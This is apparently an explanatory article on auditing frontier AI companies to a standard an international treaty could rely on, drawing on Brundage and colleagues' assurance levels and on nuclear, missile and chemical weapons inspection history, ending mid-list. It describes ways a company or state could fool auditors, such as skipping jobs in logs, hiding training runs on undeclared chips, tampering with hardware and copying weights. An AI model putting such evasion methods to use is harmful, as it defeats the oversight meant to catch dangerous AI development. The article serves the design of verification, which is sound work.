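# Auditing AI companies to the standard of an international treaty

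## What it means to audit an AI company to treaty standard

An audit of an AI company to treaty standard is an outside inspection whose findings a rival government could rely on. Its conclusions have to hold even if the company, or the government behind it, is trying to deceive the inspectors. The idea combines the older practices of auditing, in which independent experts examine a firm's private records and publish a conclusion about them, and arms control, in which states check whether other states keep their promises about weapons. The companies concerned are developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the state of the art.

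Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company in either country would train an AI model beyond a certain size until its earlier models had passed certain safety tests. Each government would need a way to check that the other country's companies were keeping to the limit. A company's own report might be false. The company could also open its best-known model to foreign testers while training another in a building they never see, and its own government might prefer that it cheat. The audit therefore has to cover the company's machines, its software and the people who make its decisions, including whatever the company would rather not show.

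### What the inspectors would be looking at

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, compares its output with the correct output, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Reinforcement learning, now a common form of training, has blurred the line between training and inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of the computing in such a run looks like ordinary use of the model.

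All of this happens on AI chips, processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network links. "Compute" means both the chips' capacity and the work they do, counted in operations. The work can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the seconds they run, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

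This arithmetic relies on chips and buildings, which an inspector can check because they are physical things that somebody made, sold and connected to the grid. Compute accounting means matching the work a company's chips could have done against the work it has declared. If the chips could have done ten times the declared work, the company has to explain the difference.

Two tools from computer security come up in almost every proposal. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns any file, whether one line of text or a whole set of weights, into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and it is impractical to find two files with the same string. A company can hand over the hash of its weights today and keep the weights secret. An inspector who sees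 the weights next year can compute the hash again and confirm that nobody has swapped them. Hashes can also protect a log. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But a hash can't show whether an entry was true when the company wrote it.

Attestation is a signed statement from a piece of hardware about which software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, and the key is meant never to leave it. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. The verifier (the inspecting side) then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes and the number together. The verifier can use the manufacturer's public certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and can compare the hashes with those of the approved software. The random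 number prevents the inspected party from reusing an answer that the chip signed earlier, when it was running approved software. The scheme fails if somebody extracts the key or alters the chip, and it covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

### Evaluation, audit and treaty verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from evaluation and verification, which people often confuse with it. An evaluation measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that operates it. The paper uses "verification" to mean confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the compute used for a model. An audit includes both. A qualified outsider with deep access to non-public information examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate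 or that the company meets a standard.

A company might say it has made its model useless to anyone trying to build a biological weapon. An evaluator asks the model dangerous questions and records the answers. An auditor also checks whether the tested model is the one customers use, reads the records of how the company decided to release it, and talks to staff. A treaty inspector also worries that the company has kept an unrestricted version and is running it elsewhere with its government's approval.

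A treaty also changes the relationship between auditor and company. Brundage and colleagues expect their audits to involve active collaboration, and a company may fix the problems that auditors find before the results come out. Under a treaty, the verifier may work for a rival government. The company may have the backing of a state that has an intelligence service and controls who enters the country, and no court above the two governments can punish fraud. The rival government can't safely assume, as an ordinary auditor can, that most of what the company says is honest.

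### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. The co-authors came from more than two dozen organisations, and the paper states that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim in it.

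An auditor at each level also has the access listed for all lower levels. The last row gives the paper's January 2026 estimate of when each kind of audit could be ready.

| | AAL-1: limited assurance | AAL-2: moderate assurance | AAL-3: high assurance | AAL-4: very high assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
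| **Access** | Queries to several versions of one system; limited internal information about it | Partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Full view inside all models; training data; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspection of data, weights and deployment settings; short-notice visits to facilities |
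| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate compute accounting | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs, and systems with the safeguards removed |
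| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| **Who audits** | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors; an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Accredited lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
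| **Readiness** | Achievable now; early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting company secrets and standardising methods | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if significant investment begins soon | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 if significant investment begins soon |

Brundage and colleagues recommended that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the few most advanced companies move up to AAL-2 soon. They left open which companies should ever undergo audits at the two upper levels, and guessed that such an audit might cost several million dollars a year.

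The large jump in coverage is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor works from samples, and has to assume that they are representative and that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-3 everything the company does is in scope, and the auditor could report, for example, that there had been no undisclosed training run above an agreed threshold. That would be enough for most purposes, but the paper concedes that a very sceptical party, one who believes the company would take any opportunity to deceive its auditors, would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. That description fits a rival government, which is why the scale has a fourth level.

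### What AAL-4 requires

Brundage and colleagues define AAL-4 as "continuous verification designed to detect active deception attempts". It rests on a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, and it provides "treaty-grade" confirmation of the company's risk profile. That profile covers the full range and size of the safety and security risks the company creates, including risks from systems that only its own staff use. Under AAL-4, if an assumption behind an important safety claim stops being true, the auditors should find out before the failure can do significant harm.

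Most of the items on the AAL-4 list address something that an AAL-3 auditor has to take on faith, such as the monitoring. A company that controls the logging software could make it skip certain jobs, and the incomplete log would look much like one from a week with little activity. AAL-4 therefore calls for tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure. The software that records where each model and dataset came from has to be open source, so that every party can read it, and formally verified, which means that somebody has proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. This proof does not show that the machines are running the proven code, which hardware attestation addresses. It also does not show that the specification covers everything, so AAL-4 includes teams that attack the verification system to find out how someone could cheat it.

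Attestation requires inspectors to trust the company's chips instead of the company, but somebody might have altered the chips before they arrived. Inspectors would therefore also test chips from the data centre for signs of tampering. They would test only a random sample, because the tests destroy the chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need about 300 tests if one chip in a hundred has been altered, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand has. Both figures assume that examiners recognise tampering whenever they see it, which is probably optimistic for a modern chip.

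The auditors can also inspect the training data, the weights and the deployment configurations, which determine the filters, tools and instructions used with a model. The same weights can be harmless in one configuration and dangerous in another, so a hash that matches the declared model is not enough to show that a deployment is safe. Software and people continuously monitor every system that bears on risk, because a company can change these settings in minutes.

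The remaining items concern people. Several independently selected audit teams have full access to the organisation and check the same things without sharing any dependencies. If they all used the same software or subcontractor, a single bribe or bug could stop all of them from detecting a violation. Inspectors interview staff and visit sites at short notice, regularly with no notice. Whistleblowers receive bounties for disclosing theft or compute that the company has left out of its accounts. Bounties can help expose a secret data centre where cryptography can't, because the site gives inspectors no logs to read but still needs people to build and run it.

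This definition lists requirements but is some way short of a design. It requires that an audit catch "even relatively small" hidden training runs, but it doesn't specify how small or what probability of detection would be good enough. It also describes the audit of a company, whereas a state that wanted to cheat could move the forbidden work to a ministry or an unaudited firm. Brundage and colleagues do expect that governments would have to take part, to give the audit legitimacy and force and to provide access to national security information. They also expect that audit teams might need security clearances and members from several countries.

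Brundage and colleagues adopted the phrase "very high assurance" to connect auditing with arms control. Auditors in other industries speak of "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and even aviation and nuclear power use "reasonable". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that "very high assurance" has no settled meaning in the auditing literature. They chose it because arms control agreements demand that degree of certainty, and because they thought AAL-4 might one day help verify cooperation between the United States and China on baseline safety and security standards. They add that advances in AI could make AAL-4 necessary for domestic regulation alone.

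In January 2026 they also judged that AAL-4 "appears infeasible today", and AAL-3 at least very difficult. Their date of late 2027 depends on investment that had not yet happened, and they called it uncertain even with that investment. They may be too optimistic, since AVERI exists to bring such audits about, and several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. But their admission that the most ambitious part of their proposal cannot yet be done is some evidence against that bias.

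### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Rivalry between states was part of the motive from the start. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage hoped that audits would help governments reduce the worst risks of an AI arms race by letting competitors trust that nobody was cutting corners to get ahead. The two governments most important to that hope began talking in 2026.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials who favoured the talks argued they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sound argument for talking, but it also suggests why inspection would be hard to agree on, since Beijing can see that supporters of the talks hope to learn about its vulnerabilities.

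By mid-September the United States and China had signed nothing on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They then held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments committed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Days later, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing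 AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that there was no commitment to slow development. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

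President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they also agreed to "minimum guardrails". It is doubtful that this phrase means much, because on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

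None of these commitments, as announced, gives either side a right to check anything. Governments choose what to report through the incident channel. The pledge on military decisions concerns armed forces, which an audit of a private company would barely cover. The exchange on testing is the most relevant to audits, because once officials compare how they test models, they will eventually be told that a particular model has passed and will want a reason to believe it.

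The American objection to going further is that limits would make the country lose its lead. Trump gave that reason in September for his reluctance to add guardrails, and Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The strength of the objection depends partly on verification. If only one side keeps a limit, the other gains an advantage, and if neither can see what the other is doing, each has to plan for that case. Reliable inspection would remove this fear, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to stay ahead whatever the other side does. It would also raise a new fear, because inspectors would have to enter the laboratories that produce the lead.

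In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

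## How certain arms-control inspectors have to be, and what they have achieved

Brundage and colleagues took the idea of very high assurance from arms control, but no arms-control treaty requires its inspectors to be certain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims instead for "credible assurances". Engineers can work out what a satellite, a camera or a seal can detect. But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has pointed out that how much detection is enough is a political question, because it depends on how much cheating would make a military difference.

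### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials first called their standard "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained it in 1979 while defending SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had to be able to identify any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, early enough to mount a sufficient response. President Reagan's administration thought earlier governments had settled for too little, and asked for "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, told the Senate in 1988 that under this standard, the United States should find out if the other side exceeded a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, in time to respond and deny it any benefit.

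These definitions are more alike than the dispute over the adjectives suggests. Both allow inspectors to miss small violations, and both require them to detect larger ones in time for the victim to respond. A country with 1,500 warheads on its missiles gains little by hiding five more, so inspectors who miss those five have still met the standard. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker tightened the standard slightly by adding that inspectors should also detect patterns of marginal violations.

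The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, which applies the "effective" test to the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, says that the ability to detect and respond to violations also deters them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, also from the Cold War, disputes this. It argues that Soviet violations continued regardless and often mattered militarily, citing the SS-25 missile, which it counts as a breach of SALT II. Heritage was a conservative think tank sceptical of arms control, but its evidence consists of things the United States had detected. If the examples are sound, they point to a failure of the American response more than of the monitoring.

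AAL-4's promise of detection before significant harm follows Nitze's pattern but is stricter, because it covers every assumption behind a key safety claim, while Nitze's test allows violations of no military significance to go undetected. The time available is also much shorter in some cases. A government that discovers hidden missiles usually has months or years to respond, for instance by building more of its own. A hidden AI training run that takes 90 days on 10,000 chips would take about nine days on 100,000, so inspectors who came every week would make at least one visit during it. But anyone with access to a one-terabyte file of weights can copy it over a ten-gigabit connection in under a quarter of an hour. No inspector could detect that in time to stop it, so a treaty that forbids such copying has to rely mainly on making it difficult.

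### How the IAEA turned the standard into numbers

Nitze could leave senators to judge what was "militarily significant", but the IAEA needs numerical thresholds so that it can tell its inspectors how many containers to open and how soon to come back. An advisory group spent several years working these out and submitted them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They are still in place almost half a century later.

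A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, including an allowance for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and a skilled designer today could probably use less, so the threshold is a convention rather than a physical limit.

Timeliness depends on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this for each kind of material and normally aims to detect a diversion within about that time. The figures below come from the 2022 edition of its glossary. Quantities of uranium include only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. High-enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

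| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| High-enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material inside irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

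The estimates assume that the state already has secret workshops, that its engineers have practised on substitute metals, and that the rest of the bomb is ready. They leave out the time needed for transport and final assembly, which would give inspectors slightly longer.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors will notice if a significant quantity has gone missing. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives 90 per cent for plutonium and high-enriched uranium, 50 per cent for less dangerous uranium, and 20 per cent for checks on the seals of containers holding the less dangerous uranium. The IAEA also limits the probability of a false alarm, generally to about 1 per cent, because every alarm leads to an investigation and possibly an accusation.

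A 50 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of low-enriched uranium is a stronger safeguard than it may seem, because the state still has to enrich the uranium further and shape it into metal, and each step gives inspectors or spies another chance to catch it. If a state has to get past three independent checks, each with a 50 per cent chance of catching it, it will evade all three one time in eight. But independence is hard to arrange when one government controls all the sites. Even odds of exposure may also be enough to deter a government, although the IAEA admits that nobody can really quantify deterrence.

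### How many containers to check

Checking every item would be slow and expensive, so inspectors take a random sample. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, the operator has falsified *d* of them, and the inspectors check *n*. The operator goes undetected only if all *d* falsified containers are among the *N* − *n* that the inspectors don't check.

The chance that one particular falsified container escapes is (*N* − *n*)/*N*, which is the same as 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, one unchecked place is taken, and the chance for the next container is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is slightly lower. The chance that all of them escape is the product of *d* such fractions. Using 1 − *n*/*N* for every one gives a simple approximation:

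chance of missing all *d* ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

Let *b* be the highest chance of failure that the inspectors will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to *b*, taking the *d*th root and rearranging gives the number of containers to check:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

Inspectors round the result up. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the IAEA's rule as an approximation to the exact probability. The approximation is cautious because it overstates the chance of a miss, since the later fractions in the product are smaller than 1 − *n*/*N*.

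If a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a thief needs 8 kilograms, *d* is 4. The required detection probability is 90 per cent, so *b* is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 200 × (1 − 0.562) is about 87.5, so the inspectors check 88 containers. (By the exact formula, 87 would be just enough.) A detection probability of 50 per cent would require only 32 checks, while 99 per cent would require 137, more than four times as many.

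Inspectors need fewer checks to detect cheating when more items have been falsified. Geist's example is a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. Somebody would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to obtain 75 kilograms, and five random checks would be enough for a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

A careful thief would avoid emptying any container. Taking 40 grams from each of the 200 plutonium containers would also yield 8 kilograms and leave every container 98 per cent full. Any sample would then include falsified containers, but a quick radiation check would not detect the missing material. The IAEA therefore combines three methods. A simple instrument shows whether nuclear material is present, a better one measures the amount to within 1 to 10 per cent, and laboratory analysis of a small sample can reveal a discrepancy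 of less than 1 per cent. For a fuel factory with 200 items, Geist's plan uses six quick checks, three careful measurements and one laboratory analysis.

These calculations all depend on *N*, the number of containers on the operator's list. If the operator keeps a second store that isn't on the list, inspectors can check every declared container and find nothing wrong.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

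This is roughly what happened in Iraq. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel stores, mainly at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. Meanwhile Iraq was building a secret industry to enrich uranium, including a large plant at Tarmiya that used electromagnets to separate isotopes. Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha. Inspectors on routine visits had access only to agreed "strategic points", so they might inspect one building with no right to enter the next. The extent of the programme came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

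The discovery made the IAEA distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check both. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can add to its existing one.

The protocol also requires states to report on uranium mines and on certain research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to a laboratory, where some instruments can analyze as little as a trillionth of a gram. Enriched uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean up, so inspectors may detect work that stopped long before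 they arrived.

The protocol still limits inspectors. They may not check a state's extra information "mechanistically or systematically", and they need approval from the IAEA's governing board to take environmental samples over a wide area. If a state has both agreements and inspectors find no sign of diversion or secret activity, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

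The agency has much narrower rights in the two countries most important to AI. The United States and China, like the other three nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for these five countries covered only the selected facilities. The agency's experience of looking for undeclared activity therefore comes almost entirely from countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and is poor evidence that Washington or Beijing would let foreigners search for undeclared data centres.

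### Missile inspections and the end of New START

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each country inspect the other's missiles. It was the first treaty to allow US and Soviet inspectors onto each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and the sites that held them. Inspectors visited those sites to check the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the work at each site had ended. Each country could also make later visits at short notice, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

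A total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single banned missile anywhere after the deadline would have been a violation. The factory at Votkinsk was an exception because it had made the banned SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the factory gate, where they measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile and could X-ray the containers. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant at Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. Neither team needed to search inside the plant it monitored, because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed.

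The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated, but the ban continued. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable. The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. More years of inspection might not have prevented this, because inspectors could visit only sites on the treaty's lists, and Russia could have kept a new missile away from those sites.

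New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Inspectors had to count permitted weapons, which is harder than confirming that banned ones are gone. The two sides updated a shared database every six months, sent each other notifications in between, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The State Department (2010) expected these arrangements to be simpler and cheaper than those under the earlier START treaty.

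New START gave each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At a missile base, the hosts gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. The hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would pick, so a false list was risky even though the inspectors saw very few of the weapons on it. Both countries used all 18 inspections in 2011, and they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications when the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* came out early in the treaty's life.

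Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia then refused to let them resume, and it also withheld data and notifications after announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The United States responded by withholding its own data and stopping Russian inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. Both countries could still monitor each other by satellite, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

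New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister said soon afterwards that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three were still not holding arms-control negotiations in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Supporters of treaty-standard AI audits are asking for intrusive inspection at a time when the United States and Russia,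 with decades of practice, have stopped inspecting each other's long-range missiles.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Governments declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors monitored the plants that destroyed them, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants.

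The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has had its greatest success with weapons that governments declared. In September 2017 it confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later somebody used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The organisation's investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

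For undeclared sites, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, although three-quarters of the organisation's executive council can block the request. No member has ever requested one. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect an accusation in return. These risks are an argument for the regular unannounced visits in AAL-4, which don't require anyone to make an accusation.

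The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When it took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the official copies, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat, provided cover for much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions for years, but they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and a later attempt to add inspections to the convention failed.

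Inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat. Equipment for growing dangerous bacteria looks much like equipment for making vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before visitors arrive and grow them again afterwards. But someone who had worked in the programme could explain what the equipment was for. AAL-4 includes payments to whistleblowers for the same reason.

### How well the comparison fits AI

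AI chips and model weights differ so much as objects of inspection that the table below treats them separately.

| | Can inspectors count it? | How visible is it? | How fast can it change? | Can someone copy it? | Who owns it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear material** | Yes, by weight | Hard to see from afar; radiation and particles close up | Days to months to become bomb parts | No | Governments and energy companies |
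| **Long-range missiles** | Yes, one by one | Satellites can see silos; mobile launchers can hide | Years to develop a new type | No; a factory has to build each one | Governments |
| **Chemical weapons** | Yes, by weight | Low; production can resemble ordinary industry | A plant can switch products fairly quickly | No, but many plants can make the ingredients | Governments; private firms make the ingredients |
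| **Biological weapons** | Hardly; a tiny sample is enough to start with | Very low | Days or weeks to grow a new batch | Yes; the organisms multiply | Governments, with similar equipment in civilian laboratories |
| **AI chips** | Yes, one by one | Satellites can see large data centres; small groups of chips can hide | Slow to manufacture; a new task takes seconds | No; very few factories can make advanced ones | Mostly private companies |
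| **Model weights** | Inspectors can count declared files but not secret copies | None from outside | Minutes to change the settings; hours or days to retrain | Yes, perfectly and in minutes | Mostly private companies; anyone, once a developer publishes them |

The chips resemble missiles in most of these respects. They come from a few factories, and inspectors can number each one and look for it later. Weights are more like bacteria, since a single stolen copy can be used to make any number of others.

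A limit on AI would usually restrict how companies use objects they are allowed to have, whereas a missile treaty can ban the object itself. The closest nuclear parallel is a plant that enriches uranium for power stations, because the same centrifuges could enrich it further for bombs. At some of these plants, IAEA inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protect technical secrets, to check that the operator is not exceeding the declared enrichment level. Their work is easier because uranium carries physical evidence of how far it has been enriched. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a finished job once it has started another, unless somebody arranged beforehand to record it.

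Several tricks that nuclear inspectors guard against have counterparts in AI. An operator can borrow plutonium from another site so that inspectors count the same material twice, and the IAEA responds by inspecting both sites at almost the same time. An AI company could likewise move chips between data centres so that inspectors count them twice. At some fuel factories, operators send data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, before they know when inspectors will arrive, so they can't adjust the figures to suit the visit. An AI company could submit hashes of its training records in the same way.

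The sampling rule also applies to AI audits. If a company has hidden 1,000 pieces of forbidden work among a million declared computing jobs, a random check of 2,300 jobs has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. This is a much smaller share than the 88 containers in 200, because *d* is much larger. But an AI inspector would need a reliable way to recognise a forbidden job, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure whether a container is short of plutonium. The company could also run the work on chips it never declared, just as Iraq never declared its enrichment plants.

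Harack, Trager and colleagues are fairly optimistic despite these differences. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that states could not reliably verify rules for computing in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. This estimate assumes that companies can spread training across many small sites and that secretive military users will be involved. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after those five years. Brundage is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for AAL-4. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draws on past cooperation between the two countries and describes methods of varying maturity that still need research and testing.

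AI also has no agreed equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium. Negotiators could set a limit on the number of operations, and inspectors could then work out how many chips and how much time a violation would take. But while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1977, Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a developer can do with a given amount of computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall below 10²⁵ within four years to give the same protection, and inspectors would have to find hidden runs less than a tenth as large.

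## Turning a company's risk into claims that can be checked

Inspectors would at least know what to measure if a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, but not if it only required a company's risk to be acceptable. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on both a forecast of what the company's systems might do and a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate. Two governments could agree that a model gives an amateur a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a nerve agent and still disagree about whether the company should release the model.

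Inspectors confirm specific facts, such as the number of chips in a building, the hash of a file or the date on which a manager approved a release. Even these can be hard to confirm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

Confirming that something does not exist is harder still. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but has no comparably simple way to prove it lacks one. A company that says "none of our models can do this" is making a claim about every model it has, including any it has not mentioned. Inspectors usually start from a declaration and look for omissions. Compute accounting also helps, because the more chip time inspectors can account for, the less remains for forbidden work.

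Anyone designing an audit has to break the company's risk into claims small enough to confirm, then work out what those claims imply about the risk.

### Four kinds of risk and three places to look

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, in which somebody uses the company's systems for a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological weapon.
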